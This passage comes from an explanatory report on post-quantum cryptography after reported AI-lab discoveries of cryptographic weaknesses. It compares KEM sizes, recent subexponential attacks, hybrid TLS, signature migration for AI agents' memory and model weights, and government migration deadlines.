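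CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but leaves open whether any improvement will reach the sizes in use. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography and choosing the highest security level that each application can support. For an agent's connection, replacing ML-KEM-768 with ML-KEM-1024 adds 864 bytes to the handshake, too few for the shops to notice.

### Unstructured lattices and other replacements

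The toy encryption scheme with arithmetic modulo 23 used an unstructured lattice, because its number pairs were random and unrelated. Anthropic found no faster quantum attack on mainstream unstructured schemes, and no faster classical attack on any lattice scheme, structured or unstructured. According to Otto, the three other papers strengthen confidence in unstructured lattices. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for their security. The strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly the models searched for attacks, and CIRG has asked AI labs to publish what they attempted and how much effort they put into each system.

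Aaronson expects the field to fall back on unstructured lattices. He recalls that when NIST chose structured lattices in 2022, he asked why engineers would not accept larger keys, but never got an answer that satisfied him. The table includes FrodoKEM, an unstructured-lattice KEM that NIST considered but did not standardize, to show how large the keys would be. It also includes HQC, NIST's code-based backup, which has no final standard yet.

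| KEM | Mathematical basis | Public key (bytes) | Ciphertext (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-768 | Structured lattice | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | Structured lattice | 1,568 | 1,568 |
| HQC, category 3 | Error-correcting codes | about 4,500 | about 9,000 |
| FrodoKEM-976 | Unstructured lattice | about 15,600 | about 15,700 |

FrodoKEM would be practical for the shops. Its key and ciphertext total about 31 KB, or 31 bytes per order if the agents keep one connection open for 1,000 orders. But the public key alone exceeds the 14,600 bytes that a new connection can typically carry at once, so opening a connection would take an extra round trip. The size would be a much bigger problem for websites that open millions of short connections. HQC is smaller because its codes also have a cyclic structure, so it too might have weaknesses that an unstructured design would avoid.

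### Slightly faster attacks on ordinary computers

CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run in slightly subexponential time without a quantum computer. The attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The task is to find out whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying all settings takes 2ⁿ attempts. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, every method needs time exponential in n. The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows a little more slowly than n.

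CIRG doesn't name a paper, but Smart (2026), *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, fits the description. ChatGPT wrote the text under the direction of the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The paper turns the equations behind a lattice scheme into a network of yes-or-no conditions and applies the new method to those conditions. The attack takes 2^O(N/√log N) steps, where N measures the size of the network.

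The improvement is small, and at realistic sizes it disappears. For a single polynomial of 256 coefficients whose secret values are all 0 or 1, with four possible errors, Smart's conditions give N = 1,024, and N/√log N is about 324. Even if the hidden factor were 1, the attack would take about 2³²⁴ steps, more than the 2²⁵⁶ needed to try every secret. ML-KEM's secrets can take more than two values, so attacking it requires a more elaborate version of the attack.

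Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, so it does no better than exhaustive search below that size. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store an input that large. Smart likewise finds no practical size at which the lattice attack would outperform conventional attacks.

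There is a similar theoretical advance against unstructured lattices. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, proves that an ordinary computer can solve some versions of learning with errors, in which the errors are small relative to the modulus, in 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) steps, where n is now the number of unknowns. The divisor ln ln n hardly grows, from 1.9 at n = 768 to 2.6 at n = 1 million. Hu notes that the result does not directly apply to ML-KEM.

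### The weaknesses that the labs have not disclosed

On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. They added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, said that such a warning from the NSA is quite rare (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

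Anthropic and OpenAI added on December 5 that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed, so a software update that keeps the same scheme would not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

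They also withhold the names of the affected schemes, so outsiders cannot tell which key sizes are at risk, how long an attack would take or what hardware it needs. Ferry thinks an attack would probably run on ordinary computers. The experts consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

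The statements narrow down which algorithms could be affected. SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, relies entirely on hash functions such as SHA-256. If the weaknesses don't affect SLH-DSA, they probably don't affect SHA-256 either, or the Merkle trees and HMAC tags that protect agent memory. RSA and elliptic curves are the most likely candidates, because the new standards are meant to replace them, but neither the agencies nor the labs have confirmed this.

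According to kjfriedo's Slovak news item *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, researchers in Bochum published a subexponential classical algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm in late October. Smart's lattice attack uses a theorem that also appears in the work on elliptic curves and in OpenAI's refutation. If the Bochum algorithm depends on the same solver, the enormous threshold that Szeider calculated would make it harmless in practice. The labs have not indicated whether their own findings are related to the Bochum algorithm.

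The NSA's guidance is mainly for classified and military networks and their suppliers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency tells operators to list the public-key algorithms they use, move to TLS 1.3 and decide what to do with equipment they cannot update. Operators must also remove several methods the government has not approved for these networks, including some that secure websites, sign software or protect cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not describe these methods as broken. For systems that cannot yet switch, the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. That would be strange advice if the NSA believed RSA was broken at every key size, though an intelligence agency may not want its advice to reveal what it knows.

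*Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies joined the call for faster migration, as did Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended using the centre's post-quantum settings for TLS and asking cloud providers about their plans, but also called for a measured approach.

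### RSA key sizes and public factoring results

Public factoring results give an idea of what attackers can do against RSA without secret methods. In 2020, Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number, with the open-source program CADO-NFS. The work would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years.

The standard formula for the number field sieve, the method used to factor RSA-250, gives a rough estimate of the work needed to break larger keys. Leaving out the formula's smaller terms, a 1,024-bit key takes about 200 times as much work as RSA-250, which a government or a large computing company could manage. A 2,048-bit key, the usual size today, takes about 230 billion times as much work as RSA-250, and a 3,072-bit key takes about four million times as much as a 2,048-bit key. This method therefore poses no danger to a 2,048-bit key on ordinary computers,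 but an undisclosed weakness in the mathematics could invalidate these estimates.

### Which recorded data is exposed

The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The risk to the shops depends on how the encryption key reached its destination.

Anyone who breaks RSA or X25519 can read recorded traffic whose keys were protected only by that scheme. This may include customer notes sent to a cloud provider, past orders, and the message that releases the data key for the weights. A thief who already has the encrypted weights can use that message to decrypt all 400 GB. The hearing histories will stay sensitive longest.

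Notes stored on the shops' own computer need no public-key cryptography. The shops can encrypt each note's key with an AES-256 master key that never leaves the machine. Neither the lattice attack nor a weakness in RSA or elliptic curves would then help someone who steals a backup read the notes. The labs' statement does not mention AES.

For connections between companies, CIRG encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. The usual hybrid, X25519MLKEM768, protects a new order from an undisclosed weakness in elliptic curves, because the attacker would also have to break ML-KEM. It also protects the order if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM on an ordinary computer.

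This hybrid is no better than ML-KEM alone against a quantum attack on lattices. Anyone with a quantum computer large enough for a practical version of Anthropic's attack could also use Shor's algorithm to break X25519. The use of hybrids, one of Aaronson's three reasons for calm, therefore doesn't help against such an attack. His other two reasons, the huge constants and the lack of a quantum computer, still hold. The table shows what each choice withstands if one of these attacks becomes practical.

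| Attack that becomes practical | X25519 alone | ML-KEM alone | X25519 with ML-KEM | ML-KEM with HQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shor's algorithm | broken | safe | safe | safe |
| Elliptic curves, ordinary computer | broken | safe | safe | safe |
| ML-KEM, ordinary computer | safe | broken | safe | safe |
| Structured lattices, quantum computer | broken | broken | broken | safe |

Combining ML-KEM and HQC would take about 16 KB per handshake. TLS software does not generally offer this combination yet, so X25519MLKEM768 is the best widely available choice, and it is far better than X25519 alone.

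### Which signatures the shops can replace

The usual advice is to replace key exchange before signatures, on the assumption that nobody can forge an ECDSA signature until a large quantum computer exists. An attack on elliptic curves using ordinary computers would make forgery possible before then. The labs see no immediate danger, but there is now a stronger reason to replace signatures where doing so is easy.

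Model publishers sign rarely, so they can use SLH-DSA even though its signatures are large and slow to produce. Neither the lattice attack nor a flaw in elliptic curves would let anyone forge those signatures. A publisher could also sign the same manifest with both ECDSA and ML-DSA and have customers require both signatures. Customers who accept either one would get no added protection, because a forger would choose the weaker scheme.

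The shops can re-sign their memory entries with ML-DSA, but they must do it while they can still trust the old Ed25519 signatures. After that, they couldn't tell a forged entry from a real one, and re-signing would give the forgery a valid new signature. HMAC tags don't need to be replaced. For orders between agents, signing speed and signature size matter more, so ML-DSA remains the practical choice. If someone later breaks ML-DSA, the companies can change their keys, but they would need independent timestamps to prove who signed the old orders.

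Signing keys inside hardware, such as the elliptic-curve keys that sign attestation reports, are harder to replace. If ECDSA were broken, an attacker could sign a false report and use it to request the weights from the shops' key service, even if the weights were perfectly encrypted. The NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

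### Homomorphic encryption and larger n

CKKS, the homomorphic encryption scheme for computing on encrypted prompts, uses the same family of lattices as ML-KEM. A ciphertext that holds 32,768 numbers has polynomials with n = 65,536, 256 times ML-KEM's value. Since the advantage of Anthropic's attack grows with n, homomorphic encryption looks like a natural target. CIRG's assessment does not discuss homomorphic encryption, and it estimates the resources needed for an attack only for ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

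As a rough check, the formula n^(log n) gives 2²⁵⁶ at n = 65,536, before the unknown factor in the exponent. Operators usually choose settings that older attacks should need about 2¹²⁸ steps to break. Reaching even that level takes such a large n because CKKS requires a modulus hundreds of bits long, which makes the older attacks easier. The factor would therefore have to be below one half for the new attack to beat the older ones, compared with below two for ML-KEM-512. But the factor also depends on k, which is smaller for CKKS, so a reliable comparison needs an estimate like the one CIRG made for the NIST standards.

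A hybrid TLS connection, which adds a second KEM, protects the client's ciphertexts from eavesdroppers but not from the server's operator. The server must receive the lattice ciphertexts to compute on them, and a curious operator could store them until a better attack appears. Switching to unstructured lattices would prevent the client from packing thousands of numbers into one ciphertext, and the computation is already some 10,000 times slower than normal. Anyone who sends hearing histories this way is relying on structured lattices to remain secure for as long as the histories are sensitive.

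### How far the migration has got

Fewer than 1% of the private keys that Ferry's company, GitGuardian, observed in November 2026 were post-quantum. Of the rest, 55% were RSA keys and 45% were elliptic-curve keys. GitGuardian looks for credentials that people have exposed by mistake, so the sample may not represent all keys. The sample also misses most of the progress in key exchange, because TLS generates a fresh ML-KEM key for each connection and does not store it. Ryan reports that most browsers and web servers, Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH support ML-KEM, but that few protocols use ML-DSA signatures so far. The sample is therefore better evidence about signing keys and other long-lived keys, where migration has barely begun.

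The deadlines differ by organization:

| Organization | Goal | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases | from January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Migration of their own systems, critical ones earlier | first half of 2027 |
| Google | Migration of its own systems | 2029 |
| US agencies, high-value and high-impact systems | Post-quantum key establishment, then signatures | end of 2030, end of 2031 |
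| US Department of War | Support in all systems, then use | end of 2030, end of 2031 |

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years later. The figures for the US Department of War come from its own strategy, in which the department also allows systems without post-quantum support to be phased out instead. Matishak and Martin give 2035 as the deadline for the remaining federal systems, whereas Otto writes that the June executive order moved it from 2035 to 2030. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells agencies to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030, which leaves room for exceptions.

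Ryan advises organizations that already use ML-KEM or ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried change is more likely to expose data than the new attack. This doesn't conflict with the NSA's call to move quickly, which concerns systems still using RSA or elliptic curves. The shops should switch their connections to X25519MLKEM768 and keep using it.

The shops can meanwhile make the next change easier through crypto-agility, which CIRG and the NSA both recommend. This would start with a list of every place where their agents, suppliers and cloud services use public-key cryptography. Each signature and encrypted key should name its algorithm, and the receiving software should accept only algorithms on its own list, as Sigstore's verifier does. The shops must also be able to switch off old algorithms. If a company discovers a hard-coded algorithm only after that algorithm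 is broken, it has no safe scheme to use while it rewrites its software.
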